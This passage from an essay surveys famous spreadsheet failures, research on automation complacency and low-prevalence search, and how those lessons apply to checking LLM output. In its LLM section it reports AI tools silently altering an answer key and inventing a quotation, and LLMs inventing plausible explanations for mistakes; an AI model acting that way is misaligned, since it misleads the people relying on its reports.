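The published totals looked reasonable too. The figures for the whole UK stayed close to 7,000 a day from 29 September to 2 October, so anyone glancing at them might have thought the epidemic was levelling off. On 4 October, with the backlog added, the total was almost 23,000.

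A person or a line of code could have caught the error by comparing the number of cases in each laboratory's file with the number in the template. This check is much simpler than reading every formula in the template, which would have revealed nothing wrong. The agency found the problem itself during the night of 2 October, about a week after the first missing cases, and handed the backlog to the tracers within hours. To fix the problem, it split the data into smaller batches.

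The people who had tested positive did get their results, so they knew to isolate, but the tracing of their contacts was delayed. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber realised that the lapse had created something close to an experiment, because chance had largely determined how many cases went missing in each area. They compared later infections and deaths in areas with many missing cases with those in areas with few, after allowing for how the epidemic had been developing in each.

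A working paper of November 2020 linked the delay to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, a 2021 article by the same researchers in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, reports that cases that got proper tracing led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over the following six weeks than the missed cases did.

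An extra 125,000 infections is about eight for each missed case. A rough calculation suggests this is possible even with a delay of only a few days, because each extra infection leads to others. If each infected person infects 1.2 others within five days, one extra infection grows to a total of about 16 in eight rounds, or just under six weeks. Each missed case would then need to have caused only about half an extra infection at the start. This calculation ignores the lockdown that began in November.

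The study's main weakness, a common one in accidental experiments, is that the areas with many missing cases may already have been heading for a worse autumn in a way the earlier data did not show. If so, the estimate would include infections that would have happened anyway. The two economists checked that the areas had followed similar paths beforehand, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Even if the true figure were a quarter of their estimate, the row limit would have contributed to hundreds of deaths. Of the four failures, this is the one in which the spreadsheet accounts for most of the harm.

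### The cancelled West Coast rail franchise

In Britain, private companies bid for the right to run trains on a route for a fixed period. On 15 August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that it intended to award the West Coast line, between London and Glasgow, to FirstGroup. Virgin, which already ran the line, challenged the decision in court. On 3 October the government cancelled the competition.

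The problem was in the department's safeguard against a company that could win by promising the government very large payments and then walk away when passenger numbers disappointed. The department required the parent company of a riskier bidder to guarantee a larger loan, which would absorb losses first. Officials calculated the size of these loans with a model that colleagues had built for another purpose, to estimate how a weaker economy would affect passenger revenue.

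That model produced amounts in real terms, which left out future inflation. Officials treated them as nominal amounts, the actual pounds that would change hands. The difference is large over a long contract. At 3% annual inflation, £200 million at the original prices corresponds to about £303 million 14 years later. Loans calculated this way were much too small for the risks they were meant to cover.

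A reader checking the arithmetic might well have approved every formula, because the mistake was in what the numbers meant, much like the heading that Irons swapped in a companion to the Wall task. Bidders had a strong interest in checking the calculation, but the department did not give them the model. It also ran the competition without outside financial advisers.

Officials found the flaws while preparing the department's defence against Virgin. The government then asked Sam Laidlaw, chief executive of the energy company Centrica and a member of the department's board, to investigate. Laidlaw's December 2012 report describes the modelling error as one failure among several. Officials had also used discretion that the published guidance had not given them, departing from the model's results to set the loans at £190 million for FirstGroup and £40 million for Virgin. Responsibility was unclear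 after a reorganisation and staff cuts, and senior managers did not act on warnings.

The spreadsheet error explains only part of the collapse. If the department had treated inflation correctly, the loans would have been larger, but it would still have applied its rules inconsistently, and Virgin would still have had grounds to sue. The Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million at least, mostly compensation to companies for the cost of their bids. Nobody can say whether a properly run competition would have had a different winner.

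### Rules for government models

The case led the Treasury to ask how many other decisions depended on similar models. Its most senior official, Nicholas Macpherson, published a *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* in March 2013. Departments reported more than 500 models they considered critical to their business. Macpherson recommended that each have a named senior owner, who would confirm that the checking was adequate for the risk, and that departments publish lists of these models.

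This settles who is responsible for checking, which many people in the Tuck survey did not know. It also requires someone to decide, before anyone has seen a strange result, how much checking a model needs.

The detailed guidance, the *Aqua Book*, followed in 2015. It gives separate roles to the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it and an assurer who makes sure it has been suitably checked. It also distinguishes verification, which is checking that a model calculates correctly, from validation, which is checking that it is the right model for the question. A tester who assumed that real amounts were wanted could have missed the rail error even in a thorough verification. As part of validation, officials should have questioned whether the model suited their purpose as soon as they borrowed it.

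In *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the National Audit Office, which audits central government, examined whether departments were following guidance on modelling. It found progress since 2013, but practice still varied between departments, and some had no up-to-date public list of their critical models. No study has compared error rates in models that followed the *Aqua Book* with those in models that did not, so the book's effect on accuracy is unknown.

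### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American companies had been under a legal duty for longer. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires a company's management to assess whether its controls over financial reporting are effective, and generally requires an outside auditor to examine them too. The law does not single out spreadsheets, but Panko and Ordway explain that when a company uses one to prepare its accounts, the process that produces and checks the file is part of those controls.

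Under the auditing standard in force at the time, a weakness was material if it left more than a remote chance that a material misstatement would go unnoticed. A common threshold for a material misstatement was 5% of revenue. Management could not call its controls effective if there was even one material weakness, and several smaller weaknesses could together count as one. The test was whether the company would catch a large error in time, so a company could fail with no errors in its accounts or pass despite a small one.

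This makes untested spreadsheets a legal problem. Panko and Ordway argue that management can hardly claim the process is under control if serious errors are common and nobody has looked for them. The argument has merit, but it relies on Panko's high error rates. A company could reasonably reply that it compares the totals with its ledgers and bank statements, which would expose many large errors without a cell-by-cell inspection. Such comparisons work less well for estimates and forecasts, where no independent total exists.

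In 2005, Panko surveyed financial professionals during a webcast for the accounting firm Deloitte. On average, about 800 people answered each question. Almost 88% said their firm used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting. Only 16% said their firm tested nearly all of them, and another 17% said it tested more than a quarter. These figures overstate the amount of testing, since most respondents apparently counted looking over a spreadsheet as a test. Regulators were also shortening the deadlines for company reports, which left less time for checking.

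Controls against error may not stop fraud. At Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, the currency trader John Rusnak hid losses that reached $691 million. The bank calculated value at risk (VaR) for each trader, using data that its back office was supposed to collect independently. Rusnak persuaded the staff to take the data from his computer, where he could easily alter it. The scheme ended when a supervisor noticed that nobody was confirming the trades. Reading the VaR formulas would not have revealed the fraud, because the false numbers were in the inputs.

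In 2007 regulators replaced the standard that Panko and Ordway describe with a more flexible one, but the duty to assess controls remains. That duty did not prevent the London Whale losses. JPMorgan later reported a material weakness for the first quarter of 2012 in how the office had valued its positions. The VaR model was used to manage risk, not to calculate profits, so an inspection of the accounts alone could have missed it.

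### What famous failures can show

A long list of such stories, like the one EuSpRIG keeps, can't measure the problem, because some kinds of error are more likely to become public than others. Suppose that 1,000 errors have each cost some organisation a million dollars, and that the wrong number looked plausible in 900 cases and absurd in 100. If 1% of the plausible errors and 20% of the absurd ones reach the news, the list will contain nine plausible errors and 20 absurd ones. A reader would conclude that costly errors usually look absurd, when nine out of ten do not. The reader also couldn't work out from the 29 stories how many errors there had been, or how many spreadsheets had caused no trouble.

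Whether an error becomes public also depends on who loses from it. Virgin had a valuable contract at stake and could afford to sue. Herndon had a published result to reproduce, and its authors agreed to share their file. A company that overpays for another because of a bad forecast faces no such challenger, and Panko and Ordway point out that its managers can easily blame unforeseeable events.

Finding an error after a disaster does not prove that the error caused it. Wrong numbers are common in ordinary spreadsheets, so investigators of a large loss should expect to find mistakes often, even when the loss had other causes. To show that an error was to blame, they have to correct it and see what changes. Herndon and colleagues had the data to do this exactly, and Fetzer and Graeber could estimate the effect from differences between areas. Nobody could do it for the London Whale, because a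 corrected VaR could have changed the loss only by changing the decisions of managers who were already ignoring other warnings.

Individual cases are much more useful for disproving general claims than for estimating how common such failures are. The division by a sum contradicts the belief that a specialist review group will catch a simple mistake in a formula, and the case of the missing tests contradicts the belief that a process is safe because it worked yesterday. To learn how often such things happen, researchers would have to draw spreadsheets at random and trace each wrong number to the decisions that relied on it, including decisions nobody complained about.

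## How checking changes when a tool is usually right

Most of the errors described so far were the user's own. If the builder of the wall spreadsheet forgets the second worker, Excel multiplies the remaining numbers correctly, but the result is still wrong. Someone who sends that bid unchecked is trusting their own work at least as much as the program. *Classification of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) calls these errors user-generated and separates them from system-generated ones, which come from the software. In Excel 97, for example, a 1925 birth date typed with a two-digit year became a date in 2025.

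Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 reported spreadsheet failures from EuSpRIG's collection. Wrong formulas, typing mistakes and mishandled data accounted for 71. Only six came from the program itself, through its limits or silent conversions, as with England's missing COVID-19 cases. But these cases isolate trust in the tool, because the user's only mistake may have been believing the output. Most research on such trust comes from outside the spreadsheet field.

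### Watching an automatic monitor

Pilots and plant operators often have to watch a machine that does a job well and step in when it fails. When people monitor such a machine less closely and miss its failures as a result, this is called automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance.

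Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. When the routine missed one, the participant was supposed to notice and respond. The routine caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions at its high setting and nine at its low setting. The setting stayed the same throughout for some participants and alternated every ten minutes for others.

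People whose routine had constant reliability noticed only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine alternated in reliability noticed about four fifths. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Good automation alone doesn't explain the poor monitoring, because the constant group included people whose routine missed seven of every 16 malfunctions throughout. People seem to have got used to looking elsewhere when reliability stayed steady, and to have kept returning to the gauges when it changed.

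When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied. So they could see the malfunctions, and missed them at other times because steering and managing fuel took their attention. Office work is similar, since few people have nothing to do except watch for mistakes in a program's output. But even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, a far higher failure rate than people would accept from a calculator or spreadsheet program.

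### Experts, training and workload

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the studies that followed and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and is not overcome by simple practice. In one such study, Metzger and Parasuraman found that experienced air traffic controllers were better at spotting a coming conflict between aircraft when they had no automatic aid than when they had one that failed to warn them.

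The review also covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid raised no alarm, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. This too affects experts, and teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey write that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis than the others did, though still not all of them. Seeing an aid fail thus seems to improve checking more than being told that it can fail, much as Panko expected feedback on people's own errors to help more than a statistic about other people's.

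Slides from NASA describe a dilemma for designers, in which more automation brings larger benefits while it works but larger problems when it fails, because the operator has lost track of the situation. The slides propose transparency, which means letting the operator see what the system is doing. This is easier than asking people to stay alert, but it only helps if they look at what the system shows them.

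### The objection that not checking can be optimal

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments of this kind do not establish complacency. A person with several things to watch should decide how often to check each one by how often it fails and how serious a missed failure would be. Someone who did this perfectly would seldom check a reliable machine, and would miss some failures that occurred between checks. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out the best rate of checking and show that people fell below it.

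The best rate of checking depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. If a program makes the $374 mistake from the wall bid in one bid out of ten, and a check always finds it, each check saves an average of $37.40, which pays for almost four hours of work at $10 an hour. If another program makes the mistake in only one bid out of 10,000, each check saves less than four cents, which pays for about 13 seconds. A contractor who never checks the second program may be making the right choice, even though the mistake will occasionally lose them $374.

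This is a serious objection to calling every missed failure a lapse, and a detection rate alone isn't enough to answer it. The constant-reliability experiment is a partial answer, because a person whose routine misses nearly half the malfunctions has good reason to keep watching. Bahner and colleagues went further by recording what people looked at and comparing it with everything they needed to see to confirm the diagnosis. Most looked at too little by that standard. But the standard assumes that a complete check is ideal, and Moray and Inagaki could reply that one isn't always worth the time.

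The contractor also needs to know the failure rate to make the calculation. Most people who use a tool that fails once in 10,000 uses will never see a failure, and they can't distinguish it from a tool that fails once in 1,000 uses with no visible sign. Low monitoring can be reasonable, but someone who chooses it without knowing the failure rate is right only by luck.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

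The calculation above assumed a check that always works. Research on visual search suggests that checks get worse as errors become rarer, even when people do look. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They varied how often a tool was present:

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 images |
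|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

This is the low-prevalence effect. When tools were rare, people gave up and answered "no" sooner. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people had mainly become less willing to say "yes", rather than less able to tell a tool from other objects.

In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare disappeared. This suggested that people had seen the target but pressed the usual key too quickly. But Wolfe's group found that with harder images, many misses remained even when people could correct themselves, so habitual key presses explain only some of the extra misses.

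Professionals also show this effect. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) added mammograms with known diagnoses to the normal workload of a breast screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

When the share of images with a tool was cut from 50% to 1%, people missed four times as large a share of the tools, but the last column of the table shows that the number they missed still fell from 35 to three per 1,000 images. In the same way, a tool that makes fewer mistakes can make checking less effective and still leave fewer errors in the output. But someone who assumed that the detection rate stayed the same would expect people to miss 7% of the tools at 1% prevalence, which is less than one per 1,000 images, when the real number was three.

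Detection rates from spreadsheet experiments may therefore be higher than reviewers achieve in offices. Panko's 60 students searched a small spreadsheet with eight errors in it, and they knew it contained some. An operational spreadsheet has errors in perhaps 1% of its formulas, so a reviewer may read dozens of correct ones before reaching the first wrong one. Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors under these conditions, because a reader who keeps finding nothing has reason to speed up. The size of any drop is unknown, since reading a formula isn't the same as scanning a picture.

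### Calculators that gave wrong answers

Pocket calculators are about as reliable as tools get, and most people who use them have done so since childhood. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers to certain problems and watched what students did. They told the students that they were testing a tutoring program.

In the first study, 120 of the students had a calculator that added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. One problem was to find the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. The other was to find the price of one credit hour when 12 cost $6,766, and the calculator showed 648 instead of 563.83. Half the students got these as word problems and half as plain arithmetic. The researchers counted a student as suspicious if they entered the calculation again or gave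 the correct answer despite what the calculator showed. Among students who used the calculator for the problem, 21% were suspicious of the grandmother's age and 7% were suspicious of the price. At the end, only four of the 120 said anything had seemed wrong.

The researchers then tried larger errors in small pilot studies. Adding 30%, 60% or 90% made little difference, so for the second study they added 120%, which made the grandmother 114. They also included two answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic. A third study repeated the second, but offered students who did well a chance to win a $5 gift card.

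| Problem | Correct answer | Suspicious, error of 15% | Suspicious, larger error | Suspicious, larger error and prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's age | 52 | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| Price per credit hour | 563.83 | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7, shown as −63 | 63 | not used | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | 0.45 | not used | 26% | 38% |

(For the price in the third study, the paper prints 28 out of 94 as 38.30%, but it is 29.8%. The printed figure is the correct one for 0.5 × 0.9, so someone probably copied it to the wrong place.)

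The size of the error mattered less than whether it clashed with something the student knew. With the larger errors, students who read about a grandmother became suspicious far more often than those who saw only a subtraction. In the first study, where a grandmother of 60 was believable, the wording made no measurable difference. In all three studies, students with better number skills were more likely to be suspicious. The prize improved students' scores on the maths questions but did not make them more suspicious overall.

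This experiment comes closest to testing the plausibility check that most managers in the Caulkins interviews relied on. Forgetting the second worker lowers the lava rock bid by 22%, not much more than the 15% error that 79% of calculator users accepted in the grandmother's age. The comparison is rough, because a contractor knows more about walls than a student knows about an invented grandmother, and has more money at stake. But the experiment gives little reason to think people would notice an error of that size at a glance.

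Moray and Inagaki's objection seems to apply only in part here. Real calculators almost never get a sum wrong, so the students had no good reason to watch for that. But people hit wrong keys and choose wrong operations, and the results look the same on the display as the faults that LaCour and colleagues programmed. A rough estimate before pressing the equals sign would catch all of these, so it may be worth checking even a perfect calculator's answer. In the first study, students with a normal calculator hardly ever typed a sum in again, although 13% got the price wrong.

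Students who became suspicious still used the calculator as often as before. That was sensible for most of the problems, since it usually gave the right answer. But in the second study, students who had caught one of the first two wrong answers were not reliably better at catching the next two. In the third study they were, so catching one error may or may not make people better at catching later ones.

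### Proofreading with a spell-checker

Unlike a calculator, a spell-checker marks possible errors and leaves the rest of the text alone. Its user can go wrong by accepting a bad correction or by assuming that unmarked text is correct. Dennis Galletta, who ran the early experiments on finding spreadsheet errors, studied both mistakes with three colleagues in "Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?" (2005).

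Students proofread a one-page business letter in Microsoft Word, some with the spelling and grammar checker on and some with it off. One passage recommended a candidate named Bales, who "has" done well in similar "rolls". The software treated the name as a plural and suggested changing "has" to "have". It did not mark "rolls", which should have been "roles", because "rolls" is also a correctly spelled word.

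In 2003, Galletta had released early results from 33 students. Without the software, students with high scores on a verbal test left an average of five errors in the letter, and those with lower scores left about 12. With it, the averages rose to 16 and 17. The software helped with mistakes it marked correctly. The extra errors came from students who changed correct text because it had a coloured line under it, or passed over errors that had none.

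The software hurt the better writers most. They left about three times as many errors with it as without it, and their advantage over the weaker writers almost disappeared. They still had their skill, but they seem to have used it mainly on the words the program had marked. This resembles the Dutch auditor's remark that a green sheet must be correct.

The experiment shows how people behave when a spell-checker fails, but its numbers don't measure how spell-checkers affect ordinary letters. The researchers chose a text with many errors that the software would miss and many correct words that it would flag as wrong. If the text had contained more ordinary typing mistakes, people using the software could well have done better than those without it.

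### Gene names turned into dates

Excel has been damaging geneticists' published data for more than 20 years. Geneticists care about this data, whereas laboratory participants may not care much about a grandmother's age or a stranger's letter.

Scientists give genes short symbols such as SEPT2 and MARCH1. When someone types, pastes or opens a list of them in Excel, the program converts these two to dates and shows 2-Sep and 1-Mar, without notifying the user. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so a SEPT2 entered in 2016 becomes 42615. Changing the cell's format back to text leaves 42615, not the name. Excel also converts identifiers with an E between digits to very large numbers, so 2310009E13 becomes 2.31E+19.

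Zeeberg and colleagues described the problem in BMC Bioinformatics in 2004 and explained how to avoid it. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta used a program to search the Excel files that accompanied articles in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, then opened every suspect file to confirm the error. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted name. In BMC Bioinformatics itself, the share was 13.8%.

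A reader can check for this error in less than a minute by sorting the column of gene names, which brings the dates and numbers to the top. In several files, Ziemann and colleagues found a date within the first few lines without sorting, so apparently no author, reviewer or editor had looked at the file carefully. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else identified the genes, so other researchers could not work out the original names from the file.

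The 2016 paper got a great deal of attention, and the group expected the errors to decline. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, tested this with a larger search of open-access genomics articles:

| Year | Papers with Excel gene lists | Share with converted names |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 936 | 30.1% |
| 2015 | 1,491 | 32.9% |
| 2016 | 1,579 | 29.8% |
| 2017 | 1,412 | 31.2% |
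| 2018 | 1,653 | 28.1% |
| 2019 | 1,823 | 32.4% |
| 2020 | 2,223 | 31.4% |

Over the whole period, 3,436 of 11,117 papers (30.9%) had the error, up from 19.6% in the earlier search. The new search covered many more journals and also recognised five-digit numbers like 42615, which the earlier one had missed, so the rise does not mean that scientists had become more careless. Those numbers accounted for 15.7% of the affected files in a subset the group examined. Leaving them out would lower the 30.9% to roughly 26%, so they explain less than half of the difference. The choice of articles presumably explains most of the rest.

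The most prestigious journals did worse than average, with 44% of papers affected in Nature and 53% in Cell. Abeysooriya and colleagues think the most likely reason is that papers in such journals come with more and longer gene lists, although they did not test this. If so, the chance of an error would grow with the amount of data, as it does in spreadsheets generally.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Some argue that a few converted names hardly affect a paper's conclusions, which is often true when the list contains thousands of genes. The group replies that the errors are a sign of a larger problem, since software that alters data without notice can make other changes that nobody thinks to look for. Other researchers also download and reuse the files, which can carry the errors into later work.

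### Warnings, new names and a new setting

The 2016 warning had no measurable effect on users. In 2014 and 2015, 31.8% of the papers with gene lists had converted names, and from 2017 to 2020 the share was 30.8%. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. Publication delays may hide some improvement in 2017, but not in 2020. The share might have risen without the warning, because researchers may have been attaching longer lists, but these figures are not evidence that the warning prevented a rise.

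To avoid the error, a person has to remember it every time they open a file and format the column as text before pasting anything in. Advice about which program to use also goes out of date. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names alone, while LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, could not be permanently stopped from converting them. By the time of their 2021 paper, the group's tests found the opposite for both programs, so a scientist who had switched to Google Sheets because of the earlier test would no longer have been protected from the error.

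In 2020 the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which assigns the official names of human genes, removed the cause of the errors instead by changing gene symbols that Excel turns into dates. It gave about 27 human genes new symbols over roughly a year, changing SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1, for example. Some people thought the announcement was a joke, according to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020*. *HGNChelper*, a paper on software that corrects gene symbols, reports that the committee later said it had changed every symbol that Excel turns into a date.

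Date errors were still common two years after the genes were renamed. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a web tool that repairs converted names, reports a small check of files published in June 2022. Of 81 files with gene symbols, 28 (35%) contained date errors. The sample is too small to show whether the rate had changed, since the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 45%. It also counts files instead of papers, and its journals were chosen with the help of a list from the regular reports that Ziemann's group publishes on affected journals. Papers take a long time to write, and many scientists were probably still working with old lists of gene names.

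Even a repair tool can't always recover the old names. Both MARCH1 and an unrelated gene called MARC1 turn into Mar-01, so if the file gives no other information about the gene, it could be either one.

The renaming also has gaps. Excel recognises month names in whatever language it is set to. Abeysooriya and colleagues found AGO2 converted to August, which can happen in Italian or Spanish, and TAMM41 apparently converted to January, which is *tammikuu* in Finnish. They also tested the gene names of other organisms and found that Excel changed 1,544 of them, across 104 groups of organisms.

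Still, indirect evidence suggests that changing the names should work. Scientists who study different species use much the same software and have read the same warnings, but the share of papers with errors was 39% for mice, 31% for humans, 15% for the plant *Arabidopsis* and 9% for chickens. Differences in the length of the lists could explain part of this. The more obvious explanation is that some species have more names that look like dates. If so, a species with no such names would have almost none of these errors, however little its researchers checked.

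In October 2023, Microsoft added a setting to Excel for Windows and Mac that turns off automatic conversion to dates, along with others for long numbers and leading zeros. The Wiert Corner (2023), a programming blog, quotes Microsoft's announcement as saying that the setting does not work while a macro, a small program that automates steps in Excel, is running. The more important limitation is that conversion stays on by default. The setting therefore helps people who already know about the problem, and they were the most likely to have formatted their columns as text before.

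The Excel setting, like the warnings, only helps if the user does something. The changes made by HGNC and LibreOffice require nothing of the user, so they protect even a student who has never heard of the problem. Researchers could measure the effect of these changes by repeating the 2021 search on papers from 2024 onwards and comparing errors in human gene names with errors in species whose gene names have not changed. A fall in errors among human genes alone would suggest that the renaming helped, while a fall across all species would suggest that the software or better habits were responsible.

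The 2016 warning may have mainly influenced the people who name genes. In The Conversation's *Excel autocorrect errors still plague genetic research, raising concerns over scientific rigour*, members of Ziemann's group say that HGNC renamed the genes because of their report. If they are right, the warning led to a change that protects the thousands of scientists who ignored it.

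## What carries over from spreadsheets to language models

Renaming a gene protects people who never check their files, but no equivalent fix covers everything that a large language model (LLM) might get wrong. Someone who asks an LLM for a price, a summary or a formula must check the answer or take it on trust. Several writers expect this to go much as it did with spreadsheets. Thorne (2024), in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models*, calls the arrival of generative AI "analogous to the introduction of the spreadsheet", since both spread because they were affordable and flexible, and both can produce errors. Office Watch's *Spreadsheets are a warning about the future of AI* summarises a column by Tim Harford that compares and contrasts spreadsheets and AI.

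Thorne's historical examples are a poor basis for the comparison. They exaggerate the effect of Reinhart and Rogoff's missing rows, and wrongly describe the people behind England's missing COVID-19 cases as unaware that they were infected. The better evidence is the research on ordinary users, which supports an argument like this:

1. LLM output looks finished whether or not it is right.
2. Many of its errors leave no mark that a reader would notice.
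3. A proper check takes longer than producing the output did.
4. People who skip the check seldom learn what they missed.
5. Much the same was true of spreadsheets, and most users relied on a glance at the result.
6. So when LLMs are routine, most users will rely on a glance, and many errors will get through.

Even if the first five statements are true, the sixth could be false. No experiment has shown that these conditions kept spreadsheet users from checking. Deadlines, tedium and overconfidence in their own work may have mattered more, and LLMs may differ from spreadsheets in ways that change how people behave.

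### How well the premises hold

The first premise is the safest. Benedict Evans observes in *Looking for AI use-cases* that LLMs are very good at making things that look right, which for some purposes is not the same as being right. Neatness is some evidence of care in a spreadsheet but not in LLM output, because an LLM writes tidy text by default. Schneier and Sanders (2025) add in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people who don't know a subject well often say so, while an LLM sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

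The second premise is true only of some errors, such as advice to put glue on pizza, which anyone can spot. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of confident mistakes by six LLMs, reports that AI tools used in its own analysis altered an answer key without notice and invented a quotation. Manual checks caught both errors before publication. With the altered key, every score would have looked normal, just as both wall bids look normal when the crew size is wrong. The study's author knew to look for such mistakes, and could report only those that were found.

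Developers have good reason to remove absurd mistakes first, because users notice them and complain. If developers do this, the remaining errors will be mostly plausible, and the second premise will become truer as models improve.

The third premise fits LLMs better than it fits spreadsheets. Software projects spend about a third of their resources on testing, so checking software takes a lot of work, but less than building it. An LLM can write a page in seconds, so reading the page carefully takes longer than writing it did. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues note in *Co-audit* (2023), a Microsoft Research paper on tools for checking AI output, that checking gets harder as the output gets more complex. Dan Davies points out in *snobby about excel* (2026) that there is a limit to how big a spreadsheet can get before its owner has to call in the IT department. People who build their own software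 with an LLM may not hit that limit.

However, whether a check is worth doing depends on how long the whole job takes compared with doing it by hand, not on how long the draft took. Suppose a bid takes two hours by hand and an LLM drafts it in one minute. A half-hour check takes 30 times as long as the draft, but the contractor still saves almost an hour and a half. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) count time this way in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, adding up prompting, evaluation and repairs. LLM users therefore have more time for checking than people who work by hand. The argument from spreadsheets implies that they won't use it for checking, because the draft is already there and skipping the check saves another half hour.

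How soon people learn of an error depends on the task. A programmer whose code crashes knows at once that something is wrong, while someone who sends out a summary that lacks an important clause may never hear about it. Panko describes people who are unaware of the errors that remain in their work, and this should therefore be as common with summaries as with budgets. But a heavy user may see more LLM answers in a week than a manager builds spreadsheets in a year, and so has many more chances to learn.

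### Reading work that someone else produced

An LLM's user did not write the output, so their position is closest to that of someone who inherits a spreadsheet from a colleague. Grossman and colleagues describe a "problem of confidence" that is the same whether a spreadsheet comes from a colleague, a student or an LLM. The recipient can easily see whether it has formulas and labels, but not whether the calculations are right.

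Srinivasa Ragavan, Sarkar and Gordon (2021), in *Spreadsheet Comprehension*, watched 15 people think aloud as they worked on other people's spreadsheets for their jobs. The participants spent about 40% of their time looking for information they needed to understand the file, and often had to guess. One guessed from the size of the numbers that two columns were in metres and kilograms, then typed those units into the file, where a later reader could take them for fact. Twelve of the 15 eventually decided to consult the spreadsheet's author.

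An LLM's user has no such author to go back to. The user can ask the model for its reasons and get an immediate answer, but Schneier and Sanders warn that LLMs can invent plausible explanations for their mistakes. Still, not having written the output may help, since people in the spreadsheet experiments did better with strangers' files than with their own. Eleven of the 15 people in the inherited-spreadsheet study checked at least some data or formulas.

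This advantage disappears when the mistake is in the request. If a contractor forgets to mention the second worker, an LLM can price the job correctly for a crew of one, and the contractor will read the answer still having forgotten the second worker. Gordon and colleagues distinguish a mistaken response from a mistaken intent. In *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models*, Thorne and Sarkar (2025) propose that users write tests before they ask for the code. A contractor who first wrote down "two people, three days, $576 with benefits" would catch a wrong labour formula, but only if they remembered the second worker when writing the test. Thorne and Sarkar describe a planned experiment, so the benefit is still a hypothesis.

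### Where LLMs differ from spreadsheets

A test of a spreadsheet formula remains valid until someone edits the file or enters unusual inputs. LLM answers are less stable. Grossman and colleagues asked an Excel assistant built on ChatGPT to model a man's spending on apples over a month. It calculated the daily costs correctly but entered them as plain numbers rather than formulas, so the model could not be reused. Repeating the request produced different spreadsheets, and the assistant itself changed during the three-month project. One good answer is therefore weaker evidence about later answers than a spreadsheet user would expect.

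The programmer Simon Willison quotes a related objection from Anthony Bucci, who rejects comparing LLMs to calculators because a calculator has well-defined uses and behaves predictably. This is a reason not to apply the calculator experiments directly to LLMs. The objection applies less to spreadsheets because, although their formulas are predictable, people use them for almost anything.

Prose also has no formulas to trace. A reader who doubts the 576 in the wall spreadsheet can click on the cell and follow it back to the wages, but to check the sentence "labour will cost $576", they must redo the sum or find another source. Checking this way takes more effort but may catch more errors, because a reader who follows someone else's formula can easily accept its method along with its arithmetic.

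LLM users also get warnings that Excel users never did. Gordon and colleagues note that AI assistants often display a notice that a response may contain errors. But the same notice appears with right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users choose which to check. Panko's warning to students and the publicity about gene names give little reason to expect the notice to have a large effect.

A more important difference is that second opinions are easier to get from language models. Asking a colleague to build the same budget five times would be impractical, but Schneier and Sanders point out that an LLM will answer the same question repeatedly without getting tired or annoyed. If a second model repeated the first one's error 40% of the time and otherwise gave a different answer, comparing the two would reveal 60% of errors, about as many as a human inspector finds. A program could make this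 comparison for every output, but someone would still have to settle the disagreements.

The weakness, as with human inspectors, is that models can make the same errors. If a request leaves out the second worker, two models may well agree on the wrong price. Directly asking a model to look for errors has also given mixed results. ICAEW's *the best and worst genais for spreadsheets* describes tests in which Thorne gave several LLMs a basic profit and loss statement with planted errors. The results were "very variable", and even models that found some errors missed others. The article cautions that newer models might do better.

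### When better models leave as many errors

The earlier checking arithmetic applies to LLM output too. With *e* now standing for the share of outputs with an error, and *c* and *d* for the checking and detection rates as before, the share with an uncaught error is

*U* = *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

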